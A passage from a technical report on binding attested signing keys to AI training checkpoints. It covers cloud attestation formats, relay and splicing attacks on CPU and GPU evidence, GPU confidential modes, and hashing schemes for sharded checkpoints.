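A verifier needs the runtime claims as well as the 138 bytes. Azure supplies them in the same file as the hardware report, starting at byte 1,236. The verifier should hash the claims exactly as they arrive instead of rebuilding them from the documentation. Microsoft's list of fields uses the name `user_data`, but its sample uses `user-data`, and the two spellings give different hashes. The file also states which hash algorithm to use, but the hardware report does not cover that statement, so a verifier should accept only algorithms it considers secure.

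Intel's service adds another step for TDX machines on Azure. According to Intel, `user-data` on these machines always holds a SHA-512 hash of the service's nonce and any customer data, so the 138 bytes would go into the hash as customer data.

The measurement also differs on Azure. According to Microsoft, the hardware report covers the paravisor and the firmware that starts the operating system, but not the operating system itself. The virtual TPM records hashes of the operating system as it loads, and signs them with its attestation key. A verifier therefore has to check the hardware report, take the virtual TPM's public key from the runtime claims, and use it to check the TPM's signed record. Only that record can show that the VM was running the developer's training image. The image must also prevent other programs from writing to the `user-data` slot.

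With this arrangement, the verifier must also trust Microsoft's paravisor. Microsoft's documentation places the virtual TPM in the paravisor, inside the guest's protected memory, and the hardware measures the paravisor at launch. If the measurement matches a paravisor the verifier trusts, the host can't substitute its own virtual TPM keys. enclaive's comparison instead describes the host as generating report data through the virtual TPM, which would be a serious weakness because the hardware is supposed to keep the host out.

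## How do existing systems bind keys to attestation?

Most deployed systems use an attested key to protect data sent to a protected machine. Intel's RA-TLS does this for encrypted connections and Apple's Private Cloud Compute for requests to AI models, while AWS Nitro Enclaves let the customer choose the key's purpose. Although none of these is a training system, a developer who signs checkpoints has to make the same decisions as their designers about where the key comes from, what can access it and when to discard it.

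### RA-TLS

A website normally proves its identity in a TLS connection with a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to check who controls a domain name. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, replaced the authority with attestation. Their server runs inside an Intel SGX enclave and prepares for connections as follows:

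1. At startup, the enclave creates a new TLS key pair in its protected memory.
2. It puts the SHA-256 hash of the public key into the report's user data. Intel's Quoting Enclave then signs the report as a quote.
3. The server sends the quote to Intel's attestation service. The service returns a signed and dated verdict that includes a copy of the measurement and the user data.
4. The server writes a standard certificate for its public key, adds Intel's verdict and Intel's certificates as extra fields, and signs it with its own private key.

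Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so the signature from the last step proves very little, and the evidence is in the extra fields. The client checks Intel's signing certificate against a root certificate it already trusts, then checks Intel's signature on the verdict. It hashes the server's public key, compares the result with the user data, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The client never has to contact Intel, and existing TLS libraries need no changes, but the certificate grows from 1,100 bytes to about 6,200.

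The enclave creates a new key each time it starts and doesn't save it, and a long-running server may also replace its key while it runs. Knauth and colleagues give this as a reason to believe the key never leaves the enclave, and they invite readers to confirm it in the source code. An operator who wants the same key after a restart can seal it, meaning the enclave encrypts the key so that only the same enclave software can recover it.

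RA-TLS uses no attestation nonce. The client instead judges freshness from the date on Intel's verdict, and Knauth and colleagues expect the server to get a new quote regularly, such as once a day. This gives the client weaker assurance about the server's current state than a nonce would. The design is still a useful precedent for checkpoints, because the evidence is complete before anyone asks for it and any number of people can check the same copy.

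### AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that runs beside a customer's ordinary one on Amazon's cloud. It has no persistent storage and communicates only with that machine, through a local socket. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the Nitro Hypervisor produces the attestation evidence. The verifier has to trust this hypervisor, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX treat the hypervisor as the main adversary. AWS isolates the enclave, issues the evidence and runs the certificate authority used to verify it.

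The application inside the enclave creates its own key pair and passes the public half to the hypervisor with its request. The hypervisor returns an attestation document, which has separate fields where SEV-SNP and TDX have only report data:

| Field | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | application | up to 1,024 bytes |
| User data | application | up to 1,024 bytes |
| Nonce | application, usually copied from the verifier | up to 1,024 bytes |
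| Measurements | hypervisor | up to 32 values of 32, 48 or 64 bytes |
| Time of creation | hypervisor | 8 bytes, in milliseconds |
| Certificate for the signing key | AWS | up to 1,024 bytes |

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about two of these limits. The validation rules in *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* allow only 512 bytes each for user data and the nonce, so a cautious developer would stay within that. The 138-byte key description from the 64-GPU example would fit in user data without hashing, so it would not need a companion file.

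An AWS Nitro Enclaves attestation document is in CBOR, inside a standard envelope for a single signature called COSE_Sign1. The signature uses ECDSA on the P-384 curve and is 96 bytes long. Gonzalez, in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, says a document is about 5 KiB without the three optional fields. AWS's root certificate is valid for 30 years, but the certificate for the key that signs the documents expires three hours after AWS issues it.

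An outside service can use the enclave's public key to encrypt data for the enclave or check its signatures. If the service encrypts its replies to the attested key, it may not need a nonce, since only the right enclave can read them. AWS's key management service ignores the nonce, according to AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, which covers a related product with the same three fields. A checkpoint signer needs the key for signatures instead of encryption. AWS sets no lifetime for the application's key, but without persistent storage the key is lost when the enclave shuts down unless the application exports it.

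### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs Apple's AI models on servers when a request is too demanding for the user's phone or computer. The original servers, which Apple calls nodes, use Apple chips and contain a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave. According to Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, the Secure Enclave generates and protects the node's keys, verifies the software at boot and attests to it.

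Apple's *Attestation process security* describes in more detail how a Secure Enclave attests a key, but it covers phones and computers that an organization manages, not PCC nodes. The operating system asks the Secure Enclave for a hardware-bound key, then requests an attestation of that key and supplies a freshness code. The attestation contains the public key, circuit board identifiers, and boot software hashes that the hardware recorded at startup.

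The Secure Enclave both creates the key and produces the attestation, so its signature can directly cover where the key is held, and the operating system cannot substitute a key from elsewhere. With report data, a verifier needs the guest's source code to learn where the private key is. Software still controls what the Secure Enclave key signs.

Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, explains that a user's device controls which nodes may read a request by encrypting its request key only to nodes whose attested measurements match a software release in a public log. Apple can't remove a release from this log without detection. It publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out, so devices may rely on a release for weeks before outside researchers can inspect it. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has released the source code for CloudAttestation,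 which checks the nodes' attestations, and for Thimble, which enforces the log rule on devices.

Apple certifies the root, makes the chips, writes the software and operates the original nodes, which gives it a conflict of interest. An AI developer that trains in its own data center has a similar conflict, although it usually doesn't make the chips. Apple has brought in outsiders to reduce this problem. Apple (2026) published the accounting firm Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over the PCC provisioning system for the year to April 2026.

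Apple has since extended PCC to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that components that could leak user data rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Someone who steals one vendor's attestation key therefore can't forge the whole set of evidence. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. A training operator could adopt both measures.

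PCC nodes have little need to keep a request key for long, because Apple requires them to process requests without retaining user data. On managed devices, by contrast, one kind of attested key lasts as long as the device stays enrolled with the organization.

### The relay attack

A report can be genuine and still describe a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. An attacker exploits this in a relay attack. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, in *Separate but Together* (2025), describe the version for a protocol that uses TLS and attestation side by side without linking them:

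1. A client opens a connection to the attacker's server and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine protected machine that runs the expected software.
3. The genuine machine returns a new report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker sends this report to the client and completes the TLS handshake on its own server, using a stolen private key for the real server's certificate.

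The client confirms that the report comes from a genuine chip and contains the right measurement and the client's own nonce, then sends its secrets to the attacker. The nonce doesn't prevent this because the report is new. The same attack works in the other direction when a client must attest itself to a server. *PRA-TLS* (2026) considers a malicious client application that passes the server's request to a clean machine and returns that machine's evidence as its own.

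RA-TLS blocks the basic attack because the report identifies the key that the server must use in the handshake, and an attacker can't complete the handshake without the private key. PCC gets similar protection by encrypting the request to the node's attested key, so an attacker in the middle who copies the attestation still can't read the request.

RA-TLS depends on the server's private key staying secret. Anyone who steals the key can present a copy of the server's certificate from any machine until clients consider Intel's attestation result too old. Weinhold and colleagues wanted attestation to remain reliable even after such a theft.

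### Linking the report to the handshake

In TLS 1.3, the two sides normally use Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Each sends a public value made from a fresh random secret, and both can then compute the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper can't. Weinhold and colleagues put a hash of this secret into the report:

linking hash = H( handshake messages, shared secret )

The messages include the client's nonce. An attacker in the middle has to run one connection with the client and another with the genuine machine. The two connections have different shared secrets, so the genuine machine's report contains a hash that the client doesn't expect. The client can therefore detect the attack even if the attacker holds the private key of the server's certificate.

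Attesting during the TLS handshake added little delay on AMD hardware. Generating an SEV-SNP report took 6 milliseconds, and the attestation added no trips across the network. With a simulated delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, connections took about 5% longer to set up than with ordinary TLS. Attesting after the handshake instead made setup take more than twice as long as ordinary TLS for delays of 10 milliseconds or more. Attesting during the handshake did require modifying the OpenSSL library, because its standard interface releases keying material only once the handshake has finished.

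*Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Tschofenig, Sheffer and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft standard, links the attestation report to the server's key. In the July 2026 version, the client sends a nonce, and the server returns evidence covering that nonce and its TLS key. The server then signs a hash of the handshake with the attested key. According to the draft, this protocol alone guarantees only that the protected environment has the key. That the environment created the key and never exported it has to be verified from the platform or its source code. The same applies to an attested signing key for checkpoints.

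That version is marked as withdrawn. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, had used ProVerif, a tool for the formal analysis of security protocols, to study seven ways of linking evidence to a handshake. They asked whether the evidence was tied to the shared secret, to the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and to the key that encrypts the application's data:

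| What the evidence covers | Shared secret | Handshake key | Application key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client nonce, the server's public key, or both | no | no | no |
| A value that TLS derives early in the handshake, alone or with a nonce or public key | yes | no | no |
| Their own proposed value | yes | yes | no |

The last column matters most to a user because the application key protects the data. None of the mechanisms reached that column, including the researchers' own. Their findings led to a published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. They list Meta's private AI processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. Contrast hashes a nonce and a public key together, which is still a sound way to commit to a key but does not tie the report to a specific connection.

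A successor draft by Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, replaces the nonce with a "binder", which both sides calculate from the opening messages and the server's public key:

base = Expand( 0, "attestation base", Hash(opening messages) )

binder = Expand( base, "attestation", Hash(server's public key) )

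Expand is a standard TLS function for deriving one value from another. The first line uses 0 where TLS would normally use a secret. Sheffer and colleagues argue that the binder still prevents relaying, because each side contributes fresh randomness to the opening messages and a correctly built protected environment checks the binder against the key it holds. Sardar and colleagues reply that relaying remains possible without a shared secret in the binder, and report formal proofs that the draft is insecure. According to the draft, its security properties still need formal validation, so for now the formal evidence favors Sardar and colleagues.

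The critics recommend attesting after the handshake, when the application key already exists. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Several of its co-authors also worked on the withdrawn draft. The drawback of this approach is the extra network trips that Weinhold and colleagues measured.

A client also has to hold back its data until it has checked the evidence. TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, does this with a client-side gate. The gate lets the client's first message through, and the server sends its part of the handshake while attestation runs. The gate queues everything else the client sends and drops it if the evidence fails the check.

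### When the key signs files

IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) requires attested TLS to provide, among other properties, a cryptographic link to the connection and fresh evidence. Someone checking a downloaded checkpoint has no connection to the training machine, which may have shut down years ago, and won't be sending it any secrets. It doesn't matter who delivers the report and the checkpoint statement, so relaying them is harmless, and it is how the developer publishes them.

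A different kind of relay is still possible if the signing program accepts digests from outside the VM. An operator can then have the program sign a checkpoint trained elsewhere, and linking the report to a handshake wouldn't prevent this.

In Secret Network's SecretVM, each new VM creates one key pair for each of two signature algorithms, and a separate attestation quote covers each public key, according to the company's *Verifiable Message Signing*. The documentation also covers an important further step, in which the application gives the quote to anyone who wants to check its signatures. This design is very close to an attested signing key for checkpoints.

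SecretVM's signing server signs any text it receives from the VM's internal container network. If a training job forwarded a digest received from outside the VM, the server would sign that too. The application can also have the private key placed in its container as a file, where a malicious library could read it and send it out. Secret Network describes the key as never exposed outside the protected environment, but that holds only if the application keeps it there. A checkpoint verifier would therefore need to examine the application as well as SecretVM's key generation.

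The AI company Cohere uses an attested key for encryption in its Model Vault Encrypted service. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, each confidential VM generates a key pair, puts the public key in report data, and regularly replaces the pair. A proxy on the customer's side checks the evidence before it encrypts requests to the key. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches a key. On Intel machines, it accepts a token from Intel Trust Authority that is valid for only a few minutes.

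These short lifetimes suit a customer who is about to send data and wants to know what the machine is running now, but someone verifying a checkpoint needs to know what the machine was running when it signed. A verifier could easily confuse the two when checking AWS's certificates, because *Verifying the root of trust* instructs readers to check that the current date falls within every certificate's validity period. If the developer in the example run saved a checkpoint every 15 minutes, a three-hour certificate would cover at most 12 of the 200. Someone who followed the instructions a month later would reject even those 12.

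The verifier can check whether the certificate was valid when the hypervisor signed the document, so the certificates don't need to be extended. This check is enough because the document only has to establish the application's key. Gonzalez's sample code switches off the date check when it verifies the certificate chain, so it would accept an old document. But then the only evidence of the date is the document itself, and someone who later stole the hypervisor's signing key could create a document with any date. An auditor or another outside party therefore has to record that the document exists when it is signed.

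Evidence for a connection may also be useless to anyone who wasn't part of it. In the protocol from Weinhold and colleagues, only the two sides know the shared secret, and they have no reason to keep it. A third party therefore can't recompute the linking hash to tell which connection the report belonged to. Cohere's proxy has a comparable limitation on AMD machines. It records the result of its check in a token signed with a key that exists only inside the running proxy. Cohere describes the token as a record of the proxy's own appraisal, not a credential from a third party.

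A checkpoint needs evidence that thousands of strangers can check independently, as they can with the RA-TLS certificate, which includes Intel's verdict. The developer has to collect all of this evidence while the VM is running, because nobody can get a new report with the same key later if the published files lack a field or a certificate.

Once Cohere's VM has switched to a new encryption key and answered the last request under the old one, it can delete the old private key, and nobody needs the old public key. A checkpoint's public key, however, stays in use for as long as people want to verify the weights. If an attacker gets the private key during that time, they can sign a false statement and backdate it, unless a public log shows which signatures existed on that date. The safest course is for the VM to erase the private key after signing the last checkpoint, which leaves the existing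 signatures valid.

An attested key also doesn't identify the company responsible for the run. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend combining attestation with an ordinary certificate, because attestation alone can allow impersonation, especially if attackers find a flaw in a whole class of hardware. A developer could sign each checkpoint statement with both its company key and the attested key. Someone who learned to forge attestation reports still couldn't publish weights in the company's name, and someone who stole the company key couldn't produce an attested statement.

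The second signature gives little protection against a dishonest developer, who holds the company key and may have physical access to the chips. A statement from an independent host would be more useful. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes evidence that a machine belongs to a particular trustworthy organization, on whose premises physical attacks are infeasible. The paper uses this evidence to protect connections, but a developer who rents machines from such an organization could also store it with each attestation report.

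## How is the GPU tied to the same key?

A training run does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, but the CPU's attestation report covers only the confidential VM. It doesn't show which GPU the VM used, or whether that GPU had any protection. The GPUs hold most of what goes into a checkpoint. In the 64-GPU example, each GPU sends about 15.3 GB to its VM at every save, and the signing program can hash only the data that arrives. If an operator could connect their own device in place of a GPU, that device could send weights from a different run, and the signing program would sign them with the attested key.

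Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode and produce their own attestation reports. A developer can therefore publish evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, but must also show that the two were working together.

### What the GPU signs

NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each GPU and certifies that key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the GPU's confidential mode. At start-up, the GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs the reports. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. The full chain of five certificates ends at NVIDIA's root. The driver supplies part of the chain, so a verifier should use its own copy of the root certificate.

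The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. It also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware), so that the verifier can fetch NVIDIA's reference values and compare them with the measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the verification results, including whether the nonce matches, whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate and whether debugging is off.

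The requester controls only the nonce. NVIDIA's programming reference *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport* gives the nonce's length as 32 bytes, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* tells users to generate one of that size. An Ed25519 public key would fill the nonce, leaving no room for a fresh random value.

The GPU's report identifies firmware but not the programs that the VM sends to the GPU during training, so a verifier has to learn about those from the VM's measurement, M. The same is true of the driver, as CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) points out. NVIDIA's results include a driver version and reference values for the driver, but the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU. The driver itself runs in the guest, where a tampered copy could interfere with the encrypted connection to the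 GPU, so it needs dm-verity or a similar check, as the training code does. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* puts the driver only inside the guest and requires someone to register the guest image's digest before production use.

### Splicing two genuine reports

Suppose an operator runs the expected image on machine A and has a genuine GPU in confidential mode on machine B. The operator passes the verifier's nonce to both machines, collects a CPU report from A and a GPU report from B, and presents them as a pair. Every signature, measurement and nonce is correct. But if the software in the VM on A accepts an older GPU, the VM could be training on one whose memory the operator can read and change.

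A shared nonce doesn't prevent this. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the guest binds the CPU evidence, the GPU evidence and its own measurements to one nonce from the verifier. This rules out old reports, but an operator can give the same nonce to two machines. A combined token has the same weakness. Intel's attestation service accepts CPU and GPU evidence together, forwards the GPU part to NVIDIA's service and returns one token with both results (Intel, 2026), but the client collects the two pieces of evidence independently, and the GPU may be local or remote.

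*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, has an optional field called `ear_all_submods_bound` that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier still needs a way to decide which value is correct.

### Linking the reports in both directions

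One method is to put the signing key into the GPU's report. If pk is the 32-byte public key and n is the verifier's 32-byte nonce, the signing program can compute

GPU nonce = SHA-256( "gpu-nonce" ‖ pk ‖ n )

and request a GPU report with the result. The GPU must have produced this report after the key and n existed, and nobody can reuse it for another key. However, pk and n are not secret. The operator can do the same calculation and have the GPU on machine B sign the result.

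The signing program can also put the GPU's report into the CPU's. It collects the GPU evidence first and hashes it into report data:

g = SHA-256( GPU report and certificates )

report data = SHA-512( key description, including g )

In the example run, adding g as an eighth field would grow the CBOR map from 138 to 173 bytes. The CPU report then proves that a guest with measurement M committed to this exact GPU evidence, so the operator can't substitute another GPU report later. The hash alone doesn't prove that the GPU evidence was new, so the signing program should use both formulas. It creates the key, derives the GPU nonce, collects the GPU report and only then requests the CPU report.

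Secret Network's *How it Works* describes a similar check of the GPU evidence against report data, but SecretVM puts only the nonce from the GPU attestation in the report data. This is weaker than using a hash of the whole GPU report, because an operator can read the nonce in the CPU report and have a different GPU sign it, producing a new GPU report that also matches.

### Where the GPU session ends

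Even with both formulas, the evidence shows only that the guest accepted a particular GPU report. The guest's request reaches the GPU through the host, which also controls which devices the guest sees. An operator could show the guest an emulated GPU that forwards the request to machine B and returns that machine's genuine report. The guest would hash this report and then send its training work to the emulator.

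Code covered by M has to prevent this by checking the encrypted session. In confidential mode, the guest's driver and the GPU use SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices, to agree on a shared secret, and they derive the keys that protect their later traffic from that secret. SPDM lets the device sign this exchange, so the guest can check that the signature comes from the same GPU as the attestation report. An emulator can't make that signature. It could forward the whole exchange to machine B, but then it wouldn't learn the secret, and the genuine GPU would be doing the training.

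*PRA-TLS* uses a more direct test to check whether two protected programs are on the same machine. Both programs derive the same key from the CPU, and one must decrypt a nonce that the other encrypted. A CPU and a GPU from different manufacturers share no such key, so the session secret has to take its place.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the session on an H100 encrypts the contents of commands passed between the driver and the GPU, but not most of their metadata. The host could reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue positions in this metadata. This may partly undermine the integrity of execution. A customer who only wants to keep data secret might tolerate that, but a checkpoint signature depends on the GPU having done the work correctly.

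### Trusted I/O

A GPU in confidential mode usually can't reach the VM's private memory. The driver encrypts data and places it in a bounce buffer, an unprotected area of memory. The GPU then copies the data out and decrypts it. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe this arrangement for the Blackwell B200, with one GPU per confidential VM.

Trusted I/O lets a VM admit a device directly to its protected memory. A standard called TDISP governs how the VM takes control of the device, and hardware encrypts the PCIe link between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) recommends this link encryption to avoid the bounce buffer's overhead. Trusted I/O would also change the evidence, because the CPU's security firmware would take part in setting up the link and locking the device to the VM, along with the guest's driver. The guest would still have to check the GPU's report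 before admitting the GPU, and hash that report into report data so that outsiders could tell which GPU it admitted.

The draft from Kostal and colleagues includes a purpose field for GPU results, set to `CC-Bounce-Buffer` in its example. The field separates confidential-computing evidence from reports that a GPU produces outside the VM for infrastructure management. A checkpoint verifier should require the purpose that matches the job. Otherwise, the operator could pass off a management report as one that the guest requested.

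### Eight GPUs in one VM

Each of the eight GPUs produces its own report. The reports can take up 64 KiB in total, before certificates, but one hash can cover them all:

g = SHA-256( SHA-256(evidence 1) ‖ … ‖ SHA-256(evidence 8) )

Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, and its sample token shows the same nonce for each GPU. With a shared nonce, an operator could submit eight reports from a single genuine GPU, so the guest and the verifier must check that all eight device identifiers are different. If the token's overall result is negative, they should also check the result for each GPU. In another of Intel's samples, one GPU passes and another fails because its driver and VBIOS versions don't match the reference files.

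During training, the GPUs constantly exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the H100 leaves both NVLink traffic and GPU memory unencrypted, while the B100 encrypts both. NVIDIA's "protected PCIe" mode for multi-GPU machines allows unencrypted NVLink traffic. Someone with physical access to those connections might be able to alter data between two genuine GPUs without changing either GPU's report. The verifier therefore needs to know the mode as well as the GPU model. Google Cloud has separate evidence formats for a single GPU, protected PCIe and multi-GPU secure passthrough. It also covers the NVSwitch chips that route NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's results can list each GPU's connections to these switches, which could help a verifier confirm that the eight GPUs belong together.

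The draft from Kostal and colleagues doesn't fit this kind of training because it assumes that GPUs share no confidential data over NVLink, and the GPUs in the example job share it constantly. Its other main assumption, that the set of GPUs never changes after launch, is easier to meet. If the operator replaces a failed GPU during the run, the guest can refuse to continue until it has checked the new GPU and requested a new CPU report for the same signing key.

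### Tests on H100 and H200 machines

CENSUS, a security company, tried to attest both chips on early-access Google Cloud machines with TDX and H100 GPUs. Intel's combined attestation didn't work there because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the evidence by hand:

1. The client sent a nonce. A server in the VM created an Ed25519 key pair and a certificate, and put the nonce and the certificate's hash in the TDX quote.
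2. The client checked the quote and opened an encrypted connection using that certificate.
3. The server chose a new nonce, attested the GPU and returned NVIDIA's signed result over the connection.

This convinces only the connected client, because NVIDIA's result doesn't refer to the VM's key. For checkpoints, the VM would also have to sign the result with its attested key or include the result's hash in report data.

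CENSUS also found that the guest had to switch the GPU to a "ready" state after every reboot, and that the GPU's report does not include this state. Installing driver version 565 instead of the recommended 550 crashed the guest's kernel. A developer would need to choose the driver carefully before publishing the expected measurement, because changing it later would change M.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the signing key conditional on the GPU check. The system runs on TDX with an H200. A kernel module that the VM measures at boot calls the driver to attest the GPU. The system then sends the CPU and GPU reports to a separate service, which runs in its own protected environment and issues a signing key according to the user's policy. The module hashes the running program, which can be a training job, and signs the hash with this key.

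This is convenient for a verifier, who can treat a valid signature as evidence that the service accepted both reports. But the verifier has to trust the service to detect splicing and to protect any copy of the private key it keeps. For checkpoints, it would be safer for the VM to create the key pair and for the service to certify only the public key.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, EnclaveX added no measurable overhead to an ordinary confidential VM. Compared with an unprotected machine, the confidential VM and GPU mode together had a throughput overhead that fell from 62.8% to 35.0% as the batches grew. These figures are for running a model, and the overhead for training could be quite different.

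### Training on GPUs without a confidential mode

Many GPUs still in use, such as the A100, have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats the GPU as untrusted and checks its work instead. The system is for differentially private training, which limits each person's influence on a model by clipping the gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) and adding random noise. The CPU's protected environment keeps the model and optimizer state, adds the noise and updates the weights. The GPU calculates and clips the gradients, and the CPU repeats this work for a random sample of steps that the GPU can't predict.

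If the CPU checks each step with probability p, and the operator submits m forged gradients that a check would reject, then

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 5%, the CPU would have about a 92% chance of detecting an operator who forges 50 steps, but only a 5% chance of detecting one who forges a single step.

GPUs and CPUs round numbers differently, so the check has to tolerate small discrepancies, and an operator could hide small changes within that tolerance. Ge and colleagues' system therefore adds up the discrepancies found in checked steps and stops the run when the total exceeds a limit. If a discrepancy is unusually large, the CPU repeats the calculation at higher precision before the check passes or fails. The system added 4.4% to 14.9% overhead to ordinary differentially private training on language tasks, while training entirely on the protected CPU was 8.0 to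 9.2 times slower.

Splicing isn't a concern in this design because it doesn't matter which GPU produced a correct gradient. The signing program can also hash the weights directly from the VM's protected memory. But Ge and colleagues tolerate up to about 50 forged steps because, in their experiments, attacks of that size barely improved the model's accuracy. They don't claim that this limit stops every attack, and an operator who wants to plant a hidden behavior may need fewer steps than one who wants better accuracy. In their language experiments, they fine-tuned models with only a few hundred million parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter example, recalculating even a small share of the steps on CPUs could take longer than the training.

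## What exactly is signed for a sharded checkpoint?

The signing program signs a checkpoint statement of about 200 bytes, rather than signing the 980 GB of files directly. The statement contains the checkpoint digest, which represents all the files, and facts about the run that produced them. The digest must be quick to compute and should still match after somebody rearranges the files. The other facts must be complete enough that an operator can't pass off a checkpoint as something it isn't.

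*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, lists three main categories of claim about a model, two of which matter here. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest under the signer's identity, so that any change to the model invalidates the claim. A provenance claim states that the model came from a particular process. Existing model-signing tools mostly make integrity claims, but a checkpoint statement needs to make both kinds.

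### Why checkpoints come in pieces

In the example run, the training software spreads the weights and optimizer state over all 64 GPUs, about 15.3 GB per GPU. At every save, it writes each GPU's piece, called a shard, to a separate file, along with a few small files that record where each shard belongs. Gathering everything into one file would take longer and need far more memory on one machine.

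Published weights also come in pieces, because hosting services limit file sizes. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends files of around 20 GB and allows at most 50 GB. GitHub's largest limit is 5 GB. The example model's two-byte weights are 140 GB, so a release would have about seven files at the recommended size. The same weights would exist in two layouts, first as part of 64 shards and later as seven files.

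### A single hash, a manifest or a tree

The simplest digest is a flat hash, where the signing program joins all the files in a fixed order and runs SHA-256 over the result. But SHA-256 processes its input in sequence, so several processors can't share the work. Someone who has only some of the files can't verify them. The joined bytes also contain no file boundaries, so moving the last megabyte of one file to the start of the next would leave the hash unchanged.

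Signing every shard separately would be worse. Red Hat warns that users could then mix and match signed files. An operator could combine 32 shards from step 10,000 with 32 from step 40,000, and all 64 signatures would verify even though the combined model never existed during training.

A manifest avoids both problems. It is a sorted list of file paths, each with the hash of that file, and one signature covers the whole list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format of this kind, which the Open Source Security Foundation developed with companies including Google and NVIDIA. The signature is in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. OMS builds on Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, but also works with ordinary keys and certificates, so an attested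 signing key could sign an OMS manifest.

The format is already in use. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite models with the standard tool. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed one of these models with the tool, then deleted a small configuration file, and the next check failed. Extra files matter too, since an unlisted file could contain code that runs when the model loads. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the directory but not in the manifest. Someone checking a checkpoint should leave this option off.

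The manifest for the example's 64 shards would be a few kilobytes long, and its hash could serve as the checkpoint digest. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, posted by ralphbean on the project's issue tracker, similarly proposes that every signed claim about a model should identify it by one root hash, which OMS tools can compute.

A Merkle tree also ends in one root hash, but lets a reader check a small part of the checkpoint with very little extra data. The signing program cuts the checkpoint into chunks and hashes each one to get a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains:

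leaf = SHA-256( 0 ‖ chunk )

node = SHA-256( 1 ‖ left child ‖ right child )

The leading 0 or 1 in each hash input distinguishes leaves from interior nodes. Without it, an attacker could take two neighboring hashes from inside the tree and present them as a 64-byte chunk of the checkpoint.

Duddu and He use a Merkle tree so that one attestation covers the answers to several users. With four leaves A, B, C and D, the root is Hash(Hash(A, B), Hash(C, D)). The user who has C needs only D and Hash(A, B), called an inclusion proof, to recompute the root.

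In the example run, splitting the 980 GB checkpoint into 64 MB chunks gives about 15,300 leaves. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, and 2^14 is 16,384, so an inclusion proof has 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total. An auditor could download a random chunk and its proof, then check the chunk against the signed root without downloading the rest of the checkpoint.

A manifest that lists chunks instead of whole files would serve most readers as well as a tree. A plain list of all 15,300 chunk hashes takes up about 490 KB, less than 1% of a 64 MB download. Sigstore's tool can already hash large files in pieces, 1 GB each by default. A tree is more useful when proofs have to be very small, or when several machines hash their own shards and need to combine the results.

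Whichever structure the developer chooses, the released weights should be separate from the rest. Most people download only the 140 GB of two-byte weights, because the other 840 GB is needed only to continue training. The signing program can build one tree over each part:

checkpoint digest = SHA-256( label ‖ weights root ‖ training-state root )

A downloader computes the weights root from the 140 GB of weights, takes the other 32-byte root from the developer's published files, combines the two, and compares the result with the signed digest. If a chunk could contain both weights and optimizer state, the downloader would lack some of the bytes needed to compute that chunk's leaf.

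### Hashing files or hashing tensors

A downloader can recompute the weights root only if the hashes don't depend on the original files. By release, the developer will probably have merged the shards and converted them to another file format, which changes every file hash but none of the weights.

The signing program can hash tensors instead. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one of the model's weight matrices, and it has a name, a number type and a shape:

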